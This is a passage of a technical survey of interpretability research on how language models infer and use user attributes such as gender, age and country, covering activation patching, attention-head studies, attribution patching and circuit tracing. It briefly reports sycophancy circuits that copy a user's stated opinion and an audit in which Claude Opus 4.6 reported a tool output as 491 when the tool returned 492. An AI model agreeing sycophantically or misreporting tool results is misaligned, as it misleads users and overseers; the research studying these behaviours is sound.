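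The deletion in the film experiment is deliberately incomplete. Let $d$ be the average difference due to race cues and $\hat p$ the direction for gender. The team subtracted the overlap with $\hat p$ from $d$ and deleted only the remainder, so $(d \cdot \hat p)\,\hat p$ stays in the activations. This helps to protect gender information, but it also leaves some evidence of race that a probe or a later layer could detect.

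Even after perfect linear erasure, a model may still be able to use the attribute. Suppose one group's activations are at -1 half the time and at 1 the other half, while the other group's are always at 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe fails, but an MLP block can easily separate the groups. Later layers may also rebuild the attribute from related information.

Yan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still detect the attribute after deletion, and they say their measures can't distinguish removing the attribute from hiding it. They cite Gonen and Goldberg, who argued in 2019 that methods for debiasing word embeddings hid gender bias without removing it. After deletion, a model could therefore stop recommending certain films but still use the attribute when the user asks about salaries.

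### When patching creates its own pathway

Patching a single direction can also make the wrong part of a model look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

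Running the network on 1 gives $(1, 0, 1)$. We then patch in the values from the run on 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as when the network runs on 5. This direction therefore seems to carry the input, but in normal operation the output comes entirely from the third value. The patch used the variation in the first value to make the second value nonzero.

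Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where the task is to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching one direction in an MLP block removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. Without the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the figure fell to 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP block had no such effect. For a direction in the residual stream, the same test lowered the figure only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They therefore recommend looking for directions in the residual stream.

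Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the third hidden value also fails the check, even though everyone agrees it is the real route. Keeping only the part of its direction that affects the output changes the patched result from 5 to 1.8. They add that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's actual choice only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

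The reply weakens the check more than it weakens the warning. Whatever one calls the result, the hidden values $(3, 2, 1)$ never occur when the toy network runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change. But in one of their toy examples, adding the average difference between two classes flips the network's decision by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input.

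The search for layers in the film experiment avoids the problem with single directions because it swaps whole activations. The deletions are also relatively safe, because they are made in the residual stream and use averages instead of a direction optimised to change the output. Much of that safety is lost at strength 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times its normal size. This may well activate something the model never uses in conversation. Setting the component to its value in the matched neutral conversation would better test whether the cue works through that direction.

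## Attention heads that carry demographic identity and preferences

The patches in the film experiment copied everything that had reached the last token at a given layer, so they can't show which components brought the demographic information there. Only attention heads move information from one token to another, so they are the natural place to look. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B for information about demographic groups, then tested whether the model uses it to answer survey questions.

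The prompts in this experiment describe a survey respondent for the model to simulate, rather than a user, and they state the respondent's identity outright, for example as a Democrat aged 30 to 49. Only one of the four prompt templates is in the first person, like a user's self-introduction. The results therefore apply to users by analogy, and only to stated attributes, since the model does not have to infer any.

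### Comparing distances between groups

Robbani used survey answers from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel for 169 groups. Each group combines one of six pairs of attributes, such as race and religion (Asian Hindus) or age and party (young Democrats). Robbani tested whether the model's activations are similar for groups with similar opinions, whereas a probe would test whether the activations distinguish the groups.

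The method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which cell in a brain. A survey and a language model have no matching parts either. But each provides a distance between any two groups, and researchers can compare the two sets of distances. (The CKA score for comparing user vectors across models rests on the same idea.)

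Robbani compared two groups' survey answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move along the answer scale to make the groups match, multiplied by how far they would move. If 60% of one group and 30% of another answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, 30% of the answers have to move one step, so the distance is 0.3. Robbani averaged this over up to 300 questions. In the model, the distance between two groups is one minus the cosine similarity between their activations at the end of the prompt.

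Here is an invented example with three groups:

| Groups compared | Survey distance (rank) | Activation distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats and older Democrats | 0.1 (1) | 0.01 (1) |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.4 (2) | 0.05 (3) |
| Young Democrats and older Republicans | 0.5 (3) | 0.04 (2) |

The score is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks. With $n$ distances and a rank difference of $d$ for each,

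$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(0+1+1)}{3 \times 8} = 0.5.$$

Robbani calls this score fidelity. Three distances are weak evidence, since a random ordering would match perfectly one time in six. The actual comparisons used 18 to 33 groups for each pair of attributes, which gives 153 to 528 distances.

### Choosing the best of 1,089 places

Robbani calculated fidelity at 33 points in the residual stream, at the outputs of 32 MLP blocks and at the 1,024 attention heads. Picking the best of so many places inflates the score, because some heads would match the survey by chance even if none represented anything about the groups.

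In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues show how serious this problem can be. They selected promising locations in a brain scan using all the data, then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier was more than 90% accurate at identifying which task people were doing, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the locations using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance.

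Robbani corrected for selection in three ways:

1. **Shuffling.** Shuffle the group labels in the survey data 2,000 times and record the best head's score each time. This is a standard approach in brain imaging, described in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002). Depending on the attributes, a winning head needed a fidelity of 0.34 to 0.46 to beat 95% of these lucky winners. The real winners did so for all six pairs.
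2. **Holding out a template.** Choose the head using three prompt templates and score it on the fourth.
3. **Splitting the groups.** Choose the head using half of the groups and score it on the other half.

The last column gives the range from the second and third corrections:

| Attribute pair | Best point in residual stream | Best head, uncorrected | Best head, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
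| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The residual-stream scores are also uncorrected maximums, though taken over only 33 places. When Robbani applied the same correction to both, heads still did better for five of the six pairs, and education and income were nearly equal (0.54 against 0.51). Each head has only 128 numbers, while the stream has 4,096, but random 128-number compressions of the stream did no better than the full stream, so the heads' smaller size doesn't explain their advantage.

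A head's output can work better than the residual stream even though the model adds that output to the stream. This is probably because cosine distance reflects everything in the stream, and most of that is the same for every group or unrelated to opinions. The information may still be in the stream, and a linear probe might well find it by giving the rest little weight.

The arrangement could also come from the identity words themselves. Robbani measured the similarity of those words with a small sentence encoder, and word similarity alone reached a fidelity of 0.21 to 0.64. The scores were highest for education and income, whose values have a natural order. Robbani then took a single head that scored well throughout and removed the part of its match that word similarity could explain.

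### Head 16 of layer 11

That head is number 16 in layer 11, counting from 0. It scored between 0.33 and 0.67 on all six attribute pairs. After the correction for word similarity, it scored between 0.35 and 0.59 on five of them. Its corrected score on the sixth pair, race and religion, was 0.23, which was not significant.

Robbani chose this head before testing it on every pair, but first noticed it because it was repeatedly among the ten best heads for individual pairs, so the test doesn't fully avoid the selection problem. Robbani cites the causal tests as independent confirmation, but this head had no useful effect on its own in those tests.

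Qwen3 8B provides better support. In this model and two versions of it trained to simulate people, heads again scored higher than the residual stream, and head 9 of layer 33 did well on every pair except race and religion. Such a head is therefore probably not unique to Mistral.

### Replacing the respondent's identity

The simplest causal test changes the prompt without editing the activations. Robbani asked the model the same question under two identities, A and B, and measured how much closer its answer came to group B's real answers when the prompt described B instead of A. The improvement averaged 0.004, compared with a total prediction error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of two age groups differed by 11 percentage points, but swapping the whole identity moved the model's answer by 1.7 points.

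Robbani summarises this result as predictions moving by under 2% of their error. The formula measures only movement towards the right answer, so movements in other directions could cancel out. But a second estimate on other questions, which Robbani describes as the movement of the predictions themselves, is also small, at 3.2% for the base model and 3.9% for the version trained to follow instructions. The exception is race and ideology, at 9.2% in the base model.

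Robbani then used activation patching to see where identity enters the answer. Copying the output of head 16 alone from one group's prompt to another's never produced a significant shift in the right direction. A stronger version copied the outputs of all 32 heads in layer 11 at the token that gave the respondent's identity, so that the change could affect later tokens. Each attribute pair had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions on which the real groups disagreed most.

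The 20 questions for the same two groups are not independent, so Robbani treated the data as 12 observations rather than 240. If the patch had no effect, each of the 12 average shifts would be as likely to be negative as positive. There are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways to assign the signs, and for race and ideology only about 8 of them give a result at least as strong as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.0020. With 12 such tests, the significance threshold is $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$.

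| Attribute pair | Fidelity (groups split) | Effect of swapping the whole identity | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.0020 |
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.23 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.27 |

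The clearest causal effect is therefore on a pair whose internal arrangement is among the least accurate. Robbani concludes that a representation can be readable, accurate about real groups and used by the model, but that none of these properties guarantees the others. Experiments with probes had already shown that a model doesn't necessarily use a representation that a probe can read, and Robbani adds accuracy about the outside world as a third property.

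The distinction is sound, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. For three of the six pairs, replacing the entire identity changes the answer by only 0.002 to 0.003, so patching had almost no effect to recover. Among the three informative pairs, patching layer 11 recovered 42% of the full effect for race and ideology and 41% for age and party. These shares are nearly identical, but the shifts differed in how consistent they were across 12 pairs of groups. The results therefore don't show that the model uses race and ideology but not age and party.

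A single fidelity score also covers both ideology and race. The model could place liberals and conservatives accurately, misplace racial groups, and rely only on ideology when it answers. Its overall score would then be low even though the information it used was accurate.

For race and religion, patching head 16 alone moved the answers away from the target group's real opinions, and did worse than patching a random head for all 12 pairs of groups. When Robbani patched in the same 128 numbers in a scrambled order, the answers changed twice as much but in no consistent direction. So replacing the head's output does affect the answers, but not in the way its accurate arrangement would lead one to expect.

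### When the prompt includes a question

Robbani measured fidelity on prompts that contained only an identity. With a survey question added, most scores at the model's answer position were much lower. Education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.10, and age and party from 0.67 to 0.39. Only race and religion rose, from 0.33 to 0.49.

This suggests a simpler explanation, that the model makes so little use of the arrangement because much of it is gone from that position by the time the model answers. Robbani argues against this because fidelity measured with a question present doesn't predict the causal effects either ($\rho = 0.03$). That correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only six attribute pairs. The identity could also remain available at earlier tokens.

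A linear probe on head 16 predicted each group's answers 21% to 31% more accurately than the model's own answers did. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang) had reported a similar advantage for internal activations, of 52% to 66% across 22 demographic groups. But Robbani added a baseline that ignores the group and predicts the average real answer of the other groups to the same question. For age and party, this baseline had an error of 0.133, lower than the probe's 0.211 and the 0.300 of the model's own answers.

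Most of the probe's advantage therefore seems to come from predicting how people in general answer a question. When Robbani ranked the groups on each question, the probe's ranking correlated with the real one at between -0.05 and 0.07, and the model's own answers did slightly better (0.06 to 0.11). Sampling noise in the survey would limit the correlation to about 0.8. These low correlations are compatible with high fidelity, which concerns distances averaged over hundreds of questions. Knowing that young Democrats and older Republicans usually disagree doesn't tell you which group is more worried about a particular issue, such as robots taking jobs.

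The causal results come from one seven-billion-parameter model, and Robbani read its opinions from the probabilities of answer letters instead of from free text. The results show that a model can contain an accurate arrangement that its answers barely reflect, but not that this is common. Zhong and colleagues found that profiles pulled the survey answers of seven models, including GPT-5.1, towards what is typical of a group, so chat models in general are unlikely to give nearly the same answers regardless of the stated identity. Each patch changed a single layer, except in one check on age and party that changed two. If several layers carry the same identity, the unpatched layers could hide the effect.

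### Heads that make a user's writing easier to predict

In *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a model worse at predicting what a particular user wrote. They called these preference heads.

Their data comes from *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for personalised writing and prediction that defines a user's profile as a record of past inputs and the outputs the user produced or approved. For a journalist, the profile contains earlier articles and their headlines, and the task is to write the headline for a new article. Other tasks involve tweets, titles of research papers, film tags and product ratings. The user's preferences are implied by the history, not stated. This is still easier than inferring someone's age from a chat, because the history contains direct examples of what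 the model has to produce, and the model can imitate them without representing anything about the person who wrote them.

For each head $h$, Zhang and colleagues compare the model's loss on the user's real text $y^*$ with and without that head:

$$\text{PCS}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{model without } h,\, y^*) - \mathcal{L}(\text{model},\, y^*)\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log probability of the tokens, so it rises when the real text becomes less likely. If removing a head raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.3, that head's preference contribution score is 0.3. The heads with the highest scores are the preference heads.

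This is an intervention, so it measures an effect, but the score doesn't separate the user's influence from the task's. A head that helps the model copy names out of the article would also score well, because the real headline contains those names. Recalculating the score with another user's history and subtracting the result from the original score would isolate the part that depends on this user.

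To strengthen personalisation, the team runs the model twice for each new token, once normally and once without the preference heads, and exaggerates the difference between the raw scores:

$$\tilde\ell = (1+\gamma)\,\ell_{\text{normal}} - \gamma\,\ell_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose a playful word scores 3 normally and 2 without the preference heads. With $\gamma = 1$, its new score is $2 \times 3 - 2 = 4$. A word that scores the same in both runs keeps that score.

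Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains over three other methods that also contrast two sets of predictions, but their results are mixed. On news headlines, their method had the highest word overlap with the real headline on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On film tags, Qwen2 7B reached 39% accuracy with it, compared with 24% with the next best method. But on titles of research papers, it came last on all three models by every measure. Human judges preferred its headlines in 40 of 100 cases and those of one rival method in 34, a gap that chance could easily produce. The comparisons also leave out the unmodified model, so they don't show how much the intervention changes its normal output.

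Results were worse with randomly chosen heads, which is evidence that the selected heads matter for these tasks. It is weaker evidence that they matter because they carry information about the user, since most random heads probably have little effect on anything.

The sets of heads hardly overlapped between users, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the model uses different internal pathways for different users. The low overlap counts against the explanation that these are only general-purpose copying heads, because then the same heads should keep appearing. But selecting heads from noisy scores would also produce low overlap. The headline data has about 18,000 examples from 1,500 users, or roughly 12 each, so a ranking of a thousand heads for one user depends heavily on chance. Splitting one user's examples in half and comparing the two sets of heads would show how much of the difference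 is noise. Robbani's split of the groups served the same purpose.

### Two meanings of "carrying" information

Robbani finds that a head carries demographic identity when the distances between its outputs for different groups resemble the real differences in opinion, whether or not anything later in the model depends on those outputs. Zhang and colleagues instead measure a head's effect. They find that a head carries a preference when the user's text becomes less predictable without it, but nobody has examined what its output represents. It could be a taste for puns, the topic of the earlier articles or the length of a typical headline.

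Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a set of early attention heads that copy an opinion from the prompt. Probes on the heads' outputs indicated that they carry the stated opinion specifically, and disabling the heads substantially reduced the model's agreement with it. In an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and in Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads, which may be one reason why patching a single head did so little in Robbani's experiment.

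The same combination would work for an implied attribute. A researcher could take two conversations whose cues suggest different genders, choose a set of heads using other conversations, and copy only those heads' outputs from one conversation to the other. The heads would carry the attribute in both senses if this changed both a probe's reading of the user's gender and the model's advice, and if copying between conversations on different topics by users of the same gender left the advice unchanged.

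## Circuit tracing from an inferred attribute to an answer

A circuit is a set of internal components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Circuit tracing tries to recover the whole path from prompt to answer. For an implied attribute, the path might run from a cue, such as kimchi jjigae for breakfast, through a representation of the user as living in South Korea, to a price in won. Patching an attention head can show that its output affects the answer, but not which words led to that output or which later components used it.

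Activation patching is too slow for tracing a circuit neuron by neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons (entries in the hidden vectors inside its MLP blocks), and each has its own value at every token. Patching these values one at a time on a 100-token prompt would take about 46 million runs, without testing any of the connections between neurons.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Attribution patching estimates the result of each patch without running it. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all activations at once. The estimated effect of copying an activation $a$ from run A into run B is

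$$(a_A - a_B) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $m$ is the output of interest and the gradient comes from run B.

Suppose $m$ is the model's score for "euro" minus its score for "yen", and two neurons have the values 1 and 3 in the Tokyo Tower run and 4 and 2 in the Eiffel Tower run. If their gradients are 2 and -0.5, the estimated effects are $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $(-1) \times (-0.5) = 0.5$, so the first neuron is the one to investigate.

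The estimate assumes that the output follows a straight line, so it can fail when the change is large. Suppose the output is $\max(0, a - 5)$ and $a$ is 1 in run B. The gradient there is 0, so the estimate is 0, but copying in a value of 9 would raise the output to 4. If the output instead has a steep gradient at the start but levels off at 1, the estimate will be far too large.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. In the example, the gradient is 0 from 1 to 5 and 1 from 5 to 9. The average is 0.5, so the estimate is $8 \times 0.5 = 4$, which is correct. However, this method takes several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models.

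In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) get better results from a single pass with a method called RelP. It runs the model normally, then treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the constant that gives the same result on that input. Where the model multiplies two activations, RelP also halves the gradient. If the activations are 3 and 4, the ordinary calculation credits each with the full product of 12, or 24 in total, while RelP credits each with 6.

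The method can also work without a second conversation, by measuring each activation from zero instead of from its value in another run. The score is then the activation times the gradient. Avoiding the second conversation helps with implied attributes, because matched conversations are hard to write for them. But this score covers everything that makes the answer likely, including components that only respond to the format of the request.

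### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows the estimated influences between a model's internal features, from the input tokens to one output token. To build one, researchers first have to decide what counts as a feature. Single neurons are hard to use as features because many respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others.

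A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It approximates an activation as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and almost all of the $f_i$ are zero for any one activation. Each direction is a sparse feature, and $f_i$ measures how active it is. A transcoder uses the same idea to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it can stand in for the block. Anthropic's 2025 method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. The result is a "replacement model" with interpretable features in place of the MLP blocks.

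The rest of the procedure is similar whether the units are sparse features or neurons:

1. Run the model on one prompt and choose the output to explain, usually the score of the most likely next token or the sum of the top few.
2. Hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values in that run, so that influences add up.
3. Calculate how much each active unit contributes to the output and to later units.
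4. Remove units and connections whose contributions fall below a threshold.
5. Group units that seem to do the same job and label each group.
6. Change the groups in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

One unit's influence on another is its activation times its effective weight on that other unit. Suppose an "Eiffel Tower" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a "France" feature, so it contributes 2 to the "France" activation. If other features contribute 1, the "France" activation is 3. If the "France" feature has a weight of 2 on the score for "euro", it adds 6 to that score. Two thirds of this, or 4, comes from the "Eiffel Tower" feature.

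*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies Anthropic's circuit-tracing method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, so an attribute the model infers about its user could in principle appear as a similar intermediate step.

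### Tracing neurons directly

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, found that learned features may not be necessary. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the outputs of MLP blocks. The team instead used the activations of neurons inside the block, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP scores, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse features.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation. Completeness measures how much remains when the circuit itself is set to its averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, and a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both. When the circuit was made of connections instead, it took roughly 100,000 of them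 to exceed 80% faithfulness, far more than anyone could inspect.

For the Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The team picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those in Claude. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other state capitals. Changing each of the other groups also changed the top answer, except for the group for the general idea of a state. The team chose the steering strength separately for each group, so the results show that the groups can affect the answer in the expected way, but not that they do so at every strength.

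Much recent work tries to remove the manual sorting. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) gives each neuron an attribution profile, which lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output word. It groups neurons with similar profiles and uses language models to describe the groups. A second model then predicts each group's attribution scores from its description. On the capitals task, predictions from the automatic descriptions correlated with the real scores about as well as predictions from human descriptions for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison may favour the automatic descriptions, because the pipeline generates several and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

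Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to group them. In 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals, its groups included one for the intermediate state. They also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had another model flag the interesting ones. Researchers know to look for Texas between Dallas and Austin, but it is much less clear what they should look for between forty ordinary messages and a salary recommendation.

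### Neurons for a user's country

Choi and colleagues used neuron-level tracing to look for a representation of the user's country in Llama 3.1 8B. They began with SelfDescribe prompts, such as the one about kimchi jjigae, that end by requesting a Wikipedia infobox about the user. As in their steering test for gender, they prefilled the start of the infobox, this time up to "country =", and used the probability of the next token as the revealed belief.

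They traced circuits for descriptions that led the model to the same country, then searched those circuits by hand for neurons that strongly influenced the answer. They chose 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea.

To test a set, they edited its neurons while the model read a description that suggested a different country. They measured each neuron's range on a large sample of web text and found the extreme value that it passes only about once in ten million tokens. They then set the neuron to between 0.1 and 0.9 times such a value. (As published, the rule assigns normally positive neurons their lowest extreme, which would work against the intended country. The charts describe steering "up" and the target country becomes more likely, so the written rule probably has the two extremes reversed.)

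The edits applied only to the tokens of the self-description, not to the request for an infobox or to the reply, so any effect on the answer had to pass through attention heads. Stronger edits made the model more likely to name the target country. This is good evidence that the model uses what these neurons add to the activations at the cue when processing later tokens.

The team also gave the edited activations to their LatentQA decoders, which had never been trained on such edits. The decoders' probability for the target country rose with the model's, "reasonably closely" according to the team. They chart this for many pairs of countries but give no overall measure of how closely the probabilities match.

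The single-layer decoder followed the edits as well as the all-layer decoder did, although it had been poor at steering the model. This is probably because the researchers chose the edits differently. In the steering test, they optimised the activations to change the decoder's answer. In this test, they chose neurons for their effect on the model's answer and only afterwards checked the decoder.

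This partly answers the objection that a decoder may reconstruct the user's words and guess from them. The text still mentions kimchi jjigae after the edit, so a decoder that relied only on the original words would keep answering "South Korea". But amplifying 14 neurons for France may also make the activations resemble those from a text about France. Both the decoder and the model could then be detecting the topic rather than an attribute of the user. A useful control would have a user describe a Korean neighbour's breakfast and then ask for an infobox about themselves.

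The experiment also tests sufficiency but not necessity, so switching off the eight South Korea neurons might leave the answer to the original kimchi prompt unchanged. Choi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons at the same strength. That strength, half of a once-in-ten-million value in many neurons at once, is very far from ordinary conversation. They also don't publish the connections that lead from "kimchi" to the chosen neurons, so they have identified influential neurons without showing the full path to the answer.

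### Neurons for a user's gender

Arora and colleagues include a small experiment on gender in the appendix of their paper on neuron circuits. In one prompt, the user goes to the gym, lifts heavy weights and asks for an infobox. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, ending with "gender =", and the model continued with "Male". They then traced the circuit back from that word. Other prompts implied that the user was female or non-binary.

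They then looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated one gender from the other two. This table lists some of the clearest examples, with each neuron's AUC for the separation and its average scores as a percentage of the output.

| Gender | Neuron's automatic description | Layer | AUC | Average score, this gender | Average score, other genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Gender indicators | 25 | 0.902 | 5.00% | 2.27% |
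| Male | Gender markers | 24 | 1.000 | 5.18% | 0.98% |
| Male | The word "gender" | 0 | 0.833 | 4.21% | 3.26% |
| Non-binary | Gender identity and pronouns | 18 | 0.999 | 10.00% | 1.81% |
| Non-binary | LGBTQ+ identities | 20 | 0.999 | 2.69% | 0.11% |

The neuron in layer 24 separates the male prompts perfectly, but it may simply help to produce the word "Male" rather than represent a male user. The Texas circuit has separate groups for the state of Texas and for saying "Austin", but the gender experiment reports no equivalent distinction. It also reports no steering of these neurons, so their effects are still estimates.

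Selecting neurons by their AUC over all the prompts makes it hard to see the other end of the path, where the model responds to specific cues. A neuron that responds to weightlifting may be essential in the gym prompt, but its AUC will be low because it is inactive when another man mentions something else. The selected neurons are those that many prompts share, and they tend to be close to the answer or to the word "gender" in the infobox.

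Arora and colleagues call their dataset "relatively contrived" and leave further study of the circuit to future work. They note that the model does not keep its inferences at a fixed token position, which makes them hard to access.

These two experiments appear to be the only published circuit-tracing results for a user attribute. Both use a short message followed by an infobox, and neither gives a complete, tested path from cue to answer. No published circuit seems to follow an implied attribute through a long conversation.

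### Many weak cues

Suppose a long conversation hints at the user's age in 40 places, and each hint accounts for 0.3% of the output score. Together they account for 12%, but pruning at 0.5%, the usual threshold in Transluce's work, would remove all of them. The graph might still contain a neuron for "older user", but with nothing visible leading to it.

*ADAG* provides some evidence that distant tokens matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens could explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. They used excerpts of 128 tokens, and the eight preceding tokens would probably explain even less in a chat of several thousand tokens.

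Attribution profiles help because they show how much a neuron depends on each token in the prompt, however far away. A profile could reveal that an "older user" neuron depends slightly on each of forty messages. But the pipeline prunes neurons before grouping them, so this neuron could be removed first. Summing a neuron's scores across tokens before applying the threshold would keep more of the weak evidence. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image generators, also combines positions to make its graphs more compact.

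### Influence through attention patterns

Zhang and colleagues divide an attention head's computation into two parts, one that determines which tokens it attends to and one that determines what information it copies from them. Standard attribution graphs trace only the copying because they hold the attention pattern fixed.

Suppose a user mentions a hip operation early in a conversation and later asks for holiday ideas. An attention head gives the operation a weight of 0.8. The information it copies would add 5 points to the score for "cruise" at a weight of 1, so it adds 4. If the model had not inferred that the user was elderly, the weight would have been only 0.2 and the head would have added 1 point, so the inference is responsible for 3 of the 4 points. The graph assigns all 4 to the hip operation and none to the inferred age.

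This is a serious gap for user attributes, because a language model could plausibly use what it infers about the user to select which earlier details matter. Interventions can reveal effects that the graph misses. When researchers switch off an "elderly user" feature in the original model, the attention patterns can change too, so the answer reflects the full effect. But researchers have to suspect that feature first, and the graph may not point to it.

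Newer tools are also meant to explain the attention pattern. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, offers graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that break attention into features and list the pairs of features that make one token attend to another. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an attribution graph to investigate why the model reported 491 as a tool's output when the tool had returned 492. The graph showed attention to both the tool's output and an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, and the model reported its earlier answer. Here an earlier inference affected a later reply, but the inference was not about the user. The same audit used other methods to examine the model's guess about a user's native language and reported no graph for it.

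### What the features leave out

Sparse features only approximate a block's output. A graph includes the difference as an error node, which can influence later features but has no interpretation. If an error node contributes 30% of a "low income" feature's activation, the graph doesn't show what information produced that 30%. Weak demographic signals may be especially likely to end up in error nodes, because a transcoder is trained to reduce total reconstruction error, and omitting a weak signal adds little to that error.

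Tracing neurons avoids the reconstruction error because neurons are part of the model. But the graph can account for a neuron's influence without making clear what the neuron represents. In the gender experiment, 7 of the 16 neurons listed for non-binary users have no description, and several others have descriptions with no obvious connection to gender, such as the word "ou" in French.

### One token of one prompt

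An attribution graph explains a single output token, so it suits a prompt that ends with "gender =" in an infobox, where the next token states the gender. In ordinary advice, no single token shows the effect of an inferred attribute. If a model recommends cautious investments to a user who seems old, the effect may appear in the choice of products, the order of the list and the warnings at the end. Tracing the first word of the reply might explain only why the model chose a generic opening such as "Here".

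*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) combines graphs for selected tokens into graphs for whole sentences. This would cover more of a reply, but someone still has to choose the tokens. Automatic annotation makes it practical to compare many prompts, which could show whether the same "older user" feature recurs. As the gender results suggest, such comparisons will tend to miss the cues, because cues differ between users.

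Researchers could also use a less resource-intensive method to decide where to trace. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) recommends generating hypotheses from written descriptions of activations, then checking them with more resource-intensive methods. In the tool-result case, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its answer in advance, and the attribution graph supported this.

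In a long conversation, researchers could use a decoder to look for the point where the model first seems to represent the user as elderly. *DifFRACT* traces backwards from individual internal features, so a graph can end at a feature instead of an output word. One graph could trace the "elderly user" feature back to earlier messages, and another could trace it forwards to a particular recommendation. Setting the feature to its usual value for younger users would then test whether the recommendation depends on the feature.

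## Claude models: a guessed native language and recognized names

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes text descriptions of a model's activations. Unlike supervised decoders, which learn from questions with known answers, an NLA learns to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian.

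### From activation to text and back

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few hundred tokens about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and outputs an activation. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the text and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big].$$

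The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to smaller errors. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

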